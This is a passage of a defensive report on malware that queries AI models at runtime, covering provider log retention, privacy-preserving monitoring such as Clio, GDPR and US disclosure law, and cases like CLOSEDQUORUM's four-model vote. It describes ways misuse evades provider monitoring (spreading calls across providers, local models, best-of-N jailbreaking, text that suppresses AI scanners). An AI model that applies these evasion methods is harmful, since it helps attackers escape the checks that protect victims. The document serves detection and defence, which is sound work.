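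Evidence from a disabled account can also help people outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a case in which the company banned a hacking group's accounts and shared the group's malicious files with the security community. Victims are harder to reach. A provider may know the IP address of an infected laptop on a home connection in Lyon, but usually only the broadband company can match that address to a customer.

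## How far may a provider look into its customers' traffic?

An analyst who reviews a suspicious API key or rechecks a ban needs some record of what the key was used for. How much of that record exists depends on the provider's terms, the customer's contract and, increasingly, the model.

### What providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a limit of 30 days for API traffic. If a classifier flags content as breaking its rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

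Google sells Gemini in two ways, under different terms. For the Gemini Developer API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* gave a retention period of 55 days in February 2026. On Google Cloud, Google normally logs only prompts from activity that its classifiers flag as suspicious, and keeps them for up to 90 days.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others on its Azure cloud, samples prompts from customers whose use looks abusive. An AI model normally reviews the sample without storing it. Microsoft stores text only for human review, and its documentation, last revised in October 2025, doesn't give a retention period. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025) reports that Microsoft removed an earlier statement about storing all prompts for up to 30 days.

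Staff at all four companies may read text that automated systems have flagged. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and look up individual requests by number. For its newest models, Anthropic limits access to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log they can't alter.

Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after replying. All four companies offer this or something close to it, usually after an approval process. Microsoft calls its version modified abuse monitoring and offers it only to customers who have a dedicated account team or are in certain programmes.

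| Arrangement | What the provider stops keeping | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Prompts and answers | Automated checks of each request |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Prompts and answers, unless flagged | Automated checks, with their results stored |
| Google Cloud, master agreement | Abuse logs of prompts, for most Google models | Automated classifiers |
| Azure, modified abuse monitoring | Text stored for human review | Automated review as each prompt arrives |

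Zero data retention on the Gemini Developer API may go further and remove some identity signals too. According to Google documentation quoted by another user in T_tax's thread, *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, Google promises to clear IP addresses and account IDs as well as text before logging. Several users complained that they could find no way to apply.

However, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for the company's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, starting on 9 June 2026. *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption that lets eligible customers use the Fable models in their internal applications without storage. To investigate severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. It may then store and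 read the text its classifiers flag.

These rules do little against malware with needs as modest as PROMPTSTEAL's, because older Claude models are still available without storage.

Zero data retention also doesn't cover every feature. OpenAI keeps objects in its Assistants API until the customer deletes them, and for 30 days afterward. The SesameOp backdoor deleted each command after fetching it, but under these terms OpenAI would still have had the command for another 30 days.

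### What each signal needs

A provider can examine a request in memory while the model answers, then discard the text. This is enough to catch openly malicious prompts, such as PROMPTFLUX's requests for code that evades antivirus software. The provider can also recognise known malware by comparing requests with prompts extracted from samples, which it can keep because they aren't customer data. Zero data retention therefore hardly affects the detection of known malware.

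It has a much larger effect on discovery. To notice that 40 accounts send the same unfamiliar template, the provider has to keep some record of the first request until the second arrives. The 128 MinHash values described earlier would be enough, and at four bytes each they take up only 512 bytes. Google uses a related method for a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on security work. It turns logged prompts into "anonymized shingles" (overlapping runs of words) and analyses them for patterns of use.

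A stored hash reveals less than the text but isn't anonymous by itself. If a clinic sends the same form letter for every patient, someone with the hashes could hash the letter with each name on a list until one matches. The provider can make this harder by mixing a secret value into the hash and destroying that value every month. The old hashes then no longer match anything, so the provider can't use them to recognize the same malware the next month.

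A provider could follow a sequence of requests by storing a label for each one, such as "lists files" or "writes ransom note". Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention, so it can add up the flags on an API key. But this only works if the classifier was already built to detect the relevant behavior when the request arrived. If ESET publishes a new malware prompt today, a provider with 30 days of stored text can search it for earlier victims, while a provider without stored text can only watch for new calls. Thirty days may not be enough, since OpenAI may have needed up to three months to find the distillation campaign it announced in September.

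Timing signals require only a log of keys, times and token counts, much of which the provider already keeps for billing. OpenAI treats such usage data separately from customer content, and puts the schema for structured output, which lists the fields an answer must contain, in the same category as usage data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to cache these schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, even under zero data retention. A schema with fields for a screen action, its coordinates and its status, which PROMPTSPY requires in its answers, could help to identify a template. However, Anthropic keeps the schemas to make structured output work, so searching them for malware would mean using them for a new purpose.

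To use identity signals, a provider needs names, payment details and network addresses, and it must be able to link each request to an account. Google promises in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* to separate unpaid users' prompts from their accounts and API keys before reviewers read the prompts. This protects users when the aim is to improve a product, but an analyst needs that link to disable a malicious key.

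### Clio and its successors

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to learn what people use Claude for without having its staff read their conversations. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Clio groups summaries with similar embeddings, and a model gives each group a title and a description without private details. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. Analysts see the groups that pass, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

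In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reproduced the true mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The coordinated activity broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did. Anthropic also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, excluding customers with zero data retention.

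The minimum group size makes Clio unsuitable for finding a single malicious key. Suppose a similar system shows only groups of at least 50 accounts. Malware on 500 machines that share one key counts as a single account, however many requests it sends. The system either hides those requests because their group is too small or, if the prompts resemble an administrator's, groups them with thousands of harmless requests under a title like "Windows system administration". Lowering the minimum to one account would reveal the malware, but it would also expose the customers the minimum is meant to protect, whose work is unlike anyone else's.

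Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google proposed a stricter version, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one user's data can change the result very much. In its basic form, the guarantee is

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If the guarantee covers everything sent with one key and ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely when the malware's key is in the data as when it isn't. This is a likelihood ratio, and it is far too low to find one malicious key among 10,000. For a group of 20 keys the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the guarantee no longer rules out finding them. Clio and Urania are therefore better suited to finding a large relay than a lone infected application.

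Anthropic's later work on agents is more useful for examining a single account. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in 2025 how a model summarises each session in which Claude operates a computer, then combines the summaries into an overview of how someone uses Claude. This can reveal a click farm, where single clicks on advertisements are harmless but thousands of them amount to fraud. A provider could apply the method to one suspicious API key. The analyst would then read about an identifiable customer's work, though in much less detail than in the original prompts.

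### Analysis without the provider's staff

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests, whereas OpenAI's older checks under zero data retention judged each interaction alone. The text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems analyse it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the text to support an appeal. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example of a pattern the system might find, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

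Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen keys, and send alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that many of the firms Anthropic consulted have rules about who may see legal or medical material, and staff already cleared to review it. It adds that these firms were a self-selected group of large buyers.

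Few attackers would get through the approval process for such a contract, so these alerts will rarely warn the attacker. The alerts are less useful against malware that uses keys stolen from 50 companies. If each company's text stays in its own storage, the same template appears once in each, and nobody sees all 50 copies. To detect the repetition, the system would have to compare hashes or other derived data between customers, which some customers may not want.

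These systems keep text away from the provider's employees, but the provider's software still has to decrypt and read it, so customers have to trust that software. In a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the hardware, and remote attestation, which lets outsiders verify which program is running there. Appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult. For example, an update that adds a new malware check changes the program that customers agreed to trust.

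### Confidential work against hidden abuse

Critics of broad monitoring can point out that nearly all the traffic a provider searches is legitimate, and much of it is confidential. A bank's prompts may describe an unannounced merger, and a law firm's may contain advice to a client. In the earlier invented example of staged checks, analysts studied about 1,000 legitimate keys to find 180 malicious ones. Even with staged checks, people in that example would read the prompts of more than five innocent customers for each malicious key they found.

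A provider may also have to keep text it promised to delete. In 2025 the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API data that it would normally have deleted. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no text of theirs to preserve.

Anthropic argues for storing traffic because some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's refusals. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't link these attempts. Anthropic also says that thieves have misused business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A stolen key is especially useful to a thief if the account has zero data retention, because the provider can't review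 the thief's past requests. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic expected its storage rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Both arguments are sound, but runtime LLM malware is a weaker reason for storing everyone's prompts than some other kinds of abuse. A provider can check requests against known samples as they arrive, and can spot a key used from hundreds of home networks without reading any prompts. It needs stored text, or at least hashes, mainly to discover new templates. However, someone usually has to read a few requests before the provider cuts off a customer, because a hash can't distinguish PROMPTSTEAL from an inventory tool. Microsoft acknowledges that its detection may be less accurate without human review. A reasonable compromise is to keep hashes and traffic records for everyone, and to keep text only for keys that look suspicious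 in those records.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people, including names in prompts and usually network addresses. It also covers a hash if its holder can link it to a person.

A provider needs a legal basis to process personal data. Consent is impractical, because attackers won't give it and victims don't know that their data has reached the provider. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR instead allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the provider or a third party, unless the affected people's interests or rights outweigh them. Recital 49, part of the law's explanatory introduction, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, including stopping the spread of malicious code, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.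 Malware that calls a model usually attacks the victim's computer and not the provider's network, so the provider would have to rely on the victims' interests as well as its own.

The data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) limits personal data to what the purpose requires. This favours looking at traffic records before text, and at a few flagged requests before a customer's whole history. If a provider could detect a shared key from its network addresses alone, it would have trouble justifying a search of every prompt for the same purpose. Article 5(1)(e) also limits how long a provider may keep personal data, but it sets no number of days, and the companies chose the periods of 30, 55 and 90 days themselves.

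Prompts can also contain information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. A provider can't easily exclude these prompts in advance, because its software has to read a prompt to find out what it contains.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. A freelance developer who loses most of their income because their account is closed could have a good claim under this article. The right belongs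 only to natural persons, so a large company couldn't bring a claim for itself.

Having an employee approve each ban without examining it may not satisfy Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that analysts almost always follow.

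The GDPR also divides responsibility between the provider and its business customers. When a shop's visitors type questions into its chatbot, the shop is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to process their data. The AI provider is the *processor*, which acts on the shop's instructions under Article 28. Anthropic is the processor when a business uses Claude through Anthropic's own API, but Amazon is the processor when the business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

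Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself to search prompts for malware becomes a controller for that search. It then needs its own legal basis and must inform the people concerned, most of whom have no account with it. Its contract with a business customer can describe the monitoring and require the customer to tell its users. This won't inform people whose documents malware has stolen, because in that case the customer is the attacker.

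### American law and sharing

The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main US federal law on stored messages, makes it a crime to access them without authorisation but exempts access that the service provider authorises (section 2701). The Act therefore does little to stop a provider from examining text on its own servers, but contracts usually impose stricter limits.

Section 2702 restricts what a provider may voluntarily disclose to others. Congress wrote it for services like email and for "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. An AI API fits the second description fairly well. But this protection applies only if the provider may not access the text for purposes other than storage and processing, so terms that allow abuse monitoring could take prompts outside it. The question is unsettled, and a cautious provider would assume that the restrictions apply:

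| Recipient | Text of prompts and answers | Account and connection records |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider or a victim | With consent, or to protect the provider's own rights or property | Allowed |
| Police, without a warrant or order | As above, in a life-threatening emergency, or if found inadvertently and apparently about a crime | With consent, in a life-threatening emergency, or to protect the provider's rights or property |

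A provider that finds text by searching for malware would find it hard to claim that it obtained the text inadvertently. Most stolen documents don't endanger anyone's life either, so the provider would often have to show that disclosure protects its own service. If it can't show this, the police can still get a warrant for the text under section 2703. They can also require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply, and can renew the request once. Under zero data retention, there may be no text to preserve.

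Another federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, allows companies to exchange technical signs of an attack despite other legal restrictions. They must first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The law lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it, so providers can't rely on it permanently.

Under the GDPR, each disclosure needs its own justification, even when both companies have good reasons to hold the data. Recital 50 supports reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. Article 10 restricts the processing of data about criminal offences, so a shared blacklist of named suspects is much riskier than a list of relay addresses and client fingerprints.

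A prompt that an analyst extracted from the malware file is the easiest evidence to share, because it didn't come from a customer's message and the restrictions on customer traffic don't apply. Other providers can search for it immediately. A prompt that a provider has seen only in its traffic is much harder to share, even if the wording is identical.

The provider can help the owner of the infected laptop in Lyon without disclosing any text. It can send the network address, the time of the calls and a description of the malware to the broadband company or to France's national computer emergency response team. US law allows a provider to give such records to a private company, and recital 49 supports emergency response teams' use of personal data for network security. The provider should send the notice quickly, while the broadband company can still tell which customer had that address.

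## How much of this malware can one provider not see?

A provider can warn the owner of an infected laptop only if the malware on it calls that provider's API. Of ten named malware families, Google would receive requests from four or five, OpenAI from two or three, and Anthropic from at most one. PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSPY and HONESTCUE query Gemini. MalTerminal and NIK C2 use OpenAI's models, x47.c uses xAI's Grok, and PROMPTSTEAL uses a model on Hugging Face. QUIETVAULT uses whichever AI tool it finds on the victim's computer, and PromptLock runs without a commercial API. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, queries models from up to four companies.

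Google's share of the count is probably too high. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* reports that Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching VirusTotal for code that calls Gemini. That search wouldn't have found malware that calls another company's model. The count also weights a prototype like MalTerminal the same as PROMPTSTEAL, which attacked real victims, so it doesn't measure what share of infected machines each company sees.

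### Four models and a vote

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how it uses language models in place of an operator. The malware queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini one after another. Each model votes for the next action from a fixed menu, and the malware runs the action with the most votes.

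The models choose from a menu of at least four options. "Steal" starts three data-theft functions at once, "inject" hides malicious code inside another program's process, and "persist" keeps the malware on the computer long-term. "Move" had no code behind it in the sample that Talos analysed. If the models tie, the malware gives priority to DeepSeek's choice, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). If no model gives a usable answer, the malware waits and tries again.

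Talos worked this out by reading the program's code. It could not watch the whole loop run because the public version contains placeholder API keys and a dummy webhook (an address where a program posts data). Development versions show that the developer inserts real keys when building the program. Talos has not confirmed any use against victims, although traces in the file connect the developer to forum posts about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. The case is therefore good evidence of how the malware is designed, but it provides no evidence of how well it works. Providers also have no key to trace, since the public version contains only placeholders.

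If CLOSEDQUORUM ran on 500 machines with one working key per provider, Google would see one key used from 500 addresses, the same list of actions in every request, and Gemini's answers. It wouldn't see the other three models' answers or the action that won, so Gemini might choose "persist" while the malware steals passwords. Even so, each provider would have a fair chance of recognising the requests. The names of the actions presumably appear in the prompt, because the program has to match the answer to one of them, and few legitimate applications ask a model to choose between stealing and injecting. Blander names would make the requests harder to spot.

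If Google disabled its key, the malware would continue with three models. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) quotes Fetterman as saying that four providers make a decision more likely even if one or two don't respond or a model refuses. The rules that Talos describes imply that a single remaining model would be enough, so all four providers would have to cut the malware off to stop the loop. If only DeepSeek and one other model remained, the malware would always follow DeepSeek's choice, because that choice wins ties.

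All four providers are much less likely to notice the malware than at least one of them is. If each has a 50 percent chance of finding the malware's key to its service within a week, and the chances are independent, the probability is about 6 percent that all four find their keys and about 94 percent that at least one does. If the first to find its key could immediately lead the others to theirs, the chance of stopping the malware within the week would rise from 6 to 94 percent. The real gap would be smaller, because all four companies receive similar prompts, and a prompt that looks harmless to one company's classifier may look harmless to the others.

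More than four companies may be involved. In the advice to defenders that Decipher quotes, Talos names OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, alongside DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini. Talos doesn't mention Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so the Qwen requests may go through OpenRouter. In that case, OpenRouter would see the victim's address, and the company running the model would see OpenRouter's.

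### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The company that answers the API calls is therefore often not the one that developed the model. When PROMPTSTEAL requested commands from Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face, Alibaba would not normally have received the requests. Anything Alibaba knew about misuse of its models could have helped the defenders only if it had told Hugging Face.

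Billy Leonard of Google Threat Intelligence Group told Axios that Google can add safety features to Gemini, but that hackers who download open models may be able to turn the guardrails down. This is a reasonable worry about future attacks, but PROMPTSTEAL's operators used a model on someone else's servers, where the host could still check prompts, limit use and revoke the key, whether or not Hugging Face did so.

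A host may still monitor less closely than a developer. Google and Anthropic can train a probe for one model and use it on all of that model's traffic, but a host that offers thousands of models would need a separate probe for each. It could instead use a classifier that reads only the text, which works with any model but costs more to run. A small hosting company is also less likely to have its own malware researchers. A large host could overcome both problems with enough money and staff.

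An attacker can also rent a server and run an open-weight model on it, in which case no AI provider sees the traffic. The company that owns the server knows who rents it and how much it is used, but normally doesn't read the prompts. However, all the infected machines then call the attacker's server, and defenders can block its address as they would for any other C2 server. Calls to Gemini or Hugging Face are much harder to block, because legitimate programs on the same network may need them.

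### Models on the victim's machine

ESET reported PromptLock in 2025, before it was clear that the malware was an academic prototype. Raz and colleagues at New York University had built it and called it Ransomware 3.0. They describe a small program that contains prompts in ordinary language instead of finished attack code. A model turns the prompts into scripts in Lua, a programming language, and the scripts differ from one victim to the next. The prototype reaches its model through Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a user's own hardware, so no commercial provider receives the requests.

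Hardware is an obstacle to running the models locally. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) write in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* that the prototype's models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, need server-class machines. The names give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. At four bits per parameter, the larger model takes up about 60 gigabytes and the smaller one about 10. A good gaming computer could therefore run the smaller model, but an ordinary office laptop would struggle.

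Some computers already have a model on them. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes a proof of concept that uses such a model to write its malicious code instead of calling an external API. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) reports that a small model shipped with a web browser completed a simulated attack in 82 percent of trials (41 of 50) with a written plan and 60 percent without one. It sent no network traffic to a provider.

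Malware could instead bring a model with it, if the model were small enough. Hortea and colleagues tested seven models with between about 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models had to write a program that lists the contents of folders, and a backdoor that accepts remote connections. They wrote each in Python, which is common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. The researchers ran the programs in a sandbox and calculated the chance that at least one of five attempts would work:

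| Model and type of request | Folder listing, Python | Folder listing, Lua | Backdoor, Python | Backdoor, Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 million parameters, plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 360 million, plain request | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion, plain request | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, plain request | 72% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, every step spelled out | 99.8% | 91% | 43% | 90% |

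Given a plain request, no model succeeded on its first attempt at even the Python folder listing more than a quarter of the time. Step-by-step instructions greatly improved the largest model's results but worsened those of the smaller models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on the Python folder listing fell from 81 to 20 percent. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, the largest model scored at least 99 percent on both tasks in both languages.

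This is less alarming than it looks, because someone who can spell out every step of a folder listing can usually write the program, which is only a few lines long. The model mainly adds variety, since it can produce different code on each machine and so avoid matching a known sample. Malware that makes five attempts also needs to find out which one worked, so the design in the study includes its own tests. The researchers used a server with a powerful graphics processor, so the results don't show how long an office laptop would take. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest model takes up 3 gigabytes, about 180 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM. A compressed version would be smaller, but the researchers didn't test one. Hortea and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malware.

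Decisions over many steps are harder still. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model could break into a practice machine full of deliberate weaknesses. A control program ranked the possible targets and blocked many of the model's faulty commands. The model gained full control through some of the machine's services, without a cloud service or a human operator, but completed only 10.9 percent of its tasks. It invented commands, misread results and repeated actions that had already failed. The model also ran on the researchers' side of the network, not inside malware on a victim's computer, where memory would be scarcer and security software might intervene.

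Local models will probably replace API calls for the simplest jobs first. The best models in the study by Hortea and colleagues date from 2024, and small models have improved since. Within a year or two, a local model on a well-equipped computer could plausibly write short scripts or choose from a menu reliably. Attacks that depend on long plans will probably need large models for longer. An API is also still convenient for attackers because it works on an old laptop and adds almost nothing to the size of the malware. If a provider sees fewer malicious calls in 2028, that wouldn't necessarily mean there is less of this malware, since some of it may have moved to local models.

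### Traffic that only looks like an API call

In November 2025 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, described malware that imitates calls to a language model. It first tries to connect directly to a fixed network address. If that fails, it sends its messages to a web address ending in /v1/chat/completions, the path OpenAI introduced for chat requests and many other companies have adopted. The server at that address belongs to the attacker and runs on Tencent's cloud.

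The malware's message contains only a scrambled block of text describing the infected computer, without the API key, model name or list of messages found in a real chat request. The reply contains a scrambled instruction, such as to take a screenshot, run a command or copy a file. Akamai acknowledges that a language model could in theory be behind the server, but nothing in the malware requires one. The malware is therefore an ordinary remote-control program in disguise, and no AI provider receives any of its traffic.

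Tencent, as the host, could see the connections, and so could the victim's network. A network monitor would see the server name of a Tencent cloud function, not that of a known AI company. The path is visible only if the victim decrypts the traffic, but then the missing fields are visible too. Akamai compared the malware's requests with its customers' requests to 151 chat addresses. The customers' requests all resembled the usual format, even though no formal standard requires it. The malware's imitation would therefore mainly fool someone who checks only the path.

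### What providers can tell one another

The gap left by malware that uses several providers is the easiest of these to close, because each provider already has part of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement gives members a way to share evidence about malware, but it doesn't show how often they do so. Of the four models that CLOSEDQUORUM queries, only Gemini comes from a founding member.

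Companies also exchange evidence case by case, as Microsoft and OpenAI did over SesameOp and Anthropic did after the distillation campaigns. Those exchanges suggest that sharing evidence works when someone has a specific case to report, but they don't show how quickly a routine exchange would work.

An API key is useful only to the company that issued it, so if Talos found a version of CLOSEDQUORUM with four working keys, it would have to send each to the right company. A prompt is more useful to share, since the malware probably sends much the same one to all four models. Network addresses may be the best evidence to share. If Google sent Mistral the addresses of 500 infected machines, Mistral could look for a key in use at most of them. Many ordinary keys would match one or two addresses by chance, but hardly any would match 400. The list would have to be recent, and privacy law limits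 how freely companies can share it.

None of this helps if the other provider doesn't act. A provider with no process for receiving such reports may leave a key active for weeks, and the malware needs only one provider that still responds to its requests.

### Searching for the malware itself

Researchers who start from files can look for malware that uses any provider's API, not just one's. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, a toolkit that Fetterman released publicly in *Introducing CAIRN* (2026). CAIRN searches the records that malware collections keep on each file, such as its readable text and its behaviour in a sandbox, so the analyst doesn't have to download or run the malware.

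CAIRN has up to 24 filters. One looks for the web addresses of AI providers, and another for text that tries to mislead AI-based scanners. A third looks for software that runs models locally, so CAIRN can find malware that never contacts a provider. The toolkit then sorts the files into three tiers. Files in the first contain traces of AI, such as a provider's address. Files in the second contain a combination of traces that suggests the malware actually uses AI, and the third is for confirmed, named families. CAIRN also links files that share features such as an uploader, a domain or an AI provider, which can help an analyst find other versions of a program.

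The toolkit has already been used to trace one technique, a text meant to suppress AI analysis, across unrelated malware samples. According to Markovic, Talos found that the text came from a security-testing instructor and appeared in these samples within 12 months of its first confirmed malicious use.

A file in the first tier may be any program with an AI feature. Talos also counts programs that attack AI systems or steal their credentials as AI-integrated malware, so the number of files CAIRN finds would overstate how many malware programs call a model. CAIRN misses the same kinds of malware as SentinelLABS' search for API keys, and Akamai's imitation wouldn't match a list of providers' addresses either, because it contacts none of them. But the prompts CAIRN finds are useful even to providers too small to hunt for malware themselves.

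### Which program made the call

As in the SesameOp case, the victim's computer can show which program made the call. It can also record what else that program did, and Talos recommends using this kind of evidence to detect CLOSEDQUORUM. According to Decipher, Talos points out that a legitimate program may contact DeepSeek, Mistral or Gemini, but few contact several of them and also either read the part of Windows that holds login credentials or hide code in other processes. Each provider sees only the calls it receives, while the computer's log shows all of them under one program's name.

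Malware that uses a local model may be detectable only on the computer it runs on. Hortea and colleagues suggest watching for sudden memory use, a processor that stays busy, and repeated cycles in which a program writes code, runs it, fails and writes it again. Games and video editors also keep a processor busy, and coding agents go through the same cycles. Unlike a provider, the company that owns the computer can check whether anyone installed a coding agent on it.

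With QUIETVAULT, the log would list only the victim's own AI tool, but a log that also records what started each program can still help. A developer usually starts the tool by typing a command, and the log would show if a newly installed software package had started it instead, with a prompt about finding passwords.

Large companies often pay for software that records what programs do on their machines, but families and small shops usually don't. If widespread malware contained an API key, much of the traffic on that key would come from these unmonitored machines, and the provider may have the only useful record of what happened on them.

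A victim with good logs can also help the provider find a key that nobody has found in a sample. Suppose a company discovers that an unknown program on one laptop called Gemini at 10:32:07, 11:32:09 and 12:32:04. Hundreds of employees may share the company's network address, and several may have used Gemini within a few seconds of any one call. But very few keys would match all three times, so Google could probably find the right one and then search for other addresses that use it.
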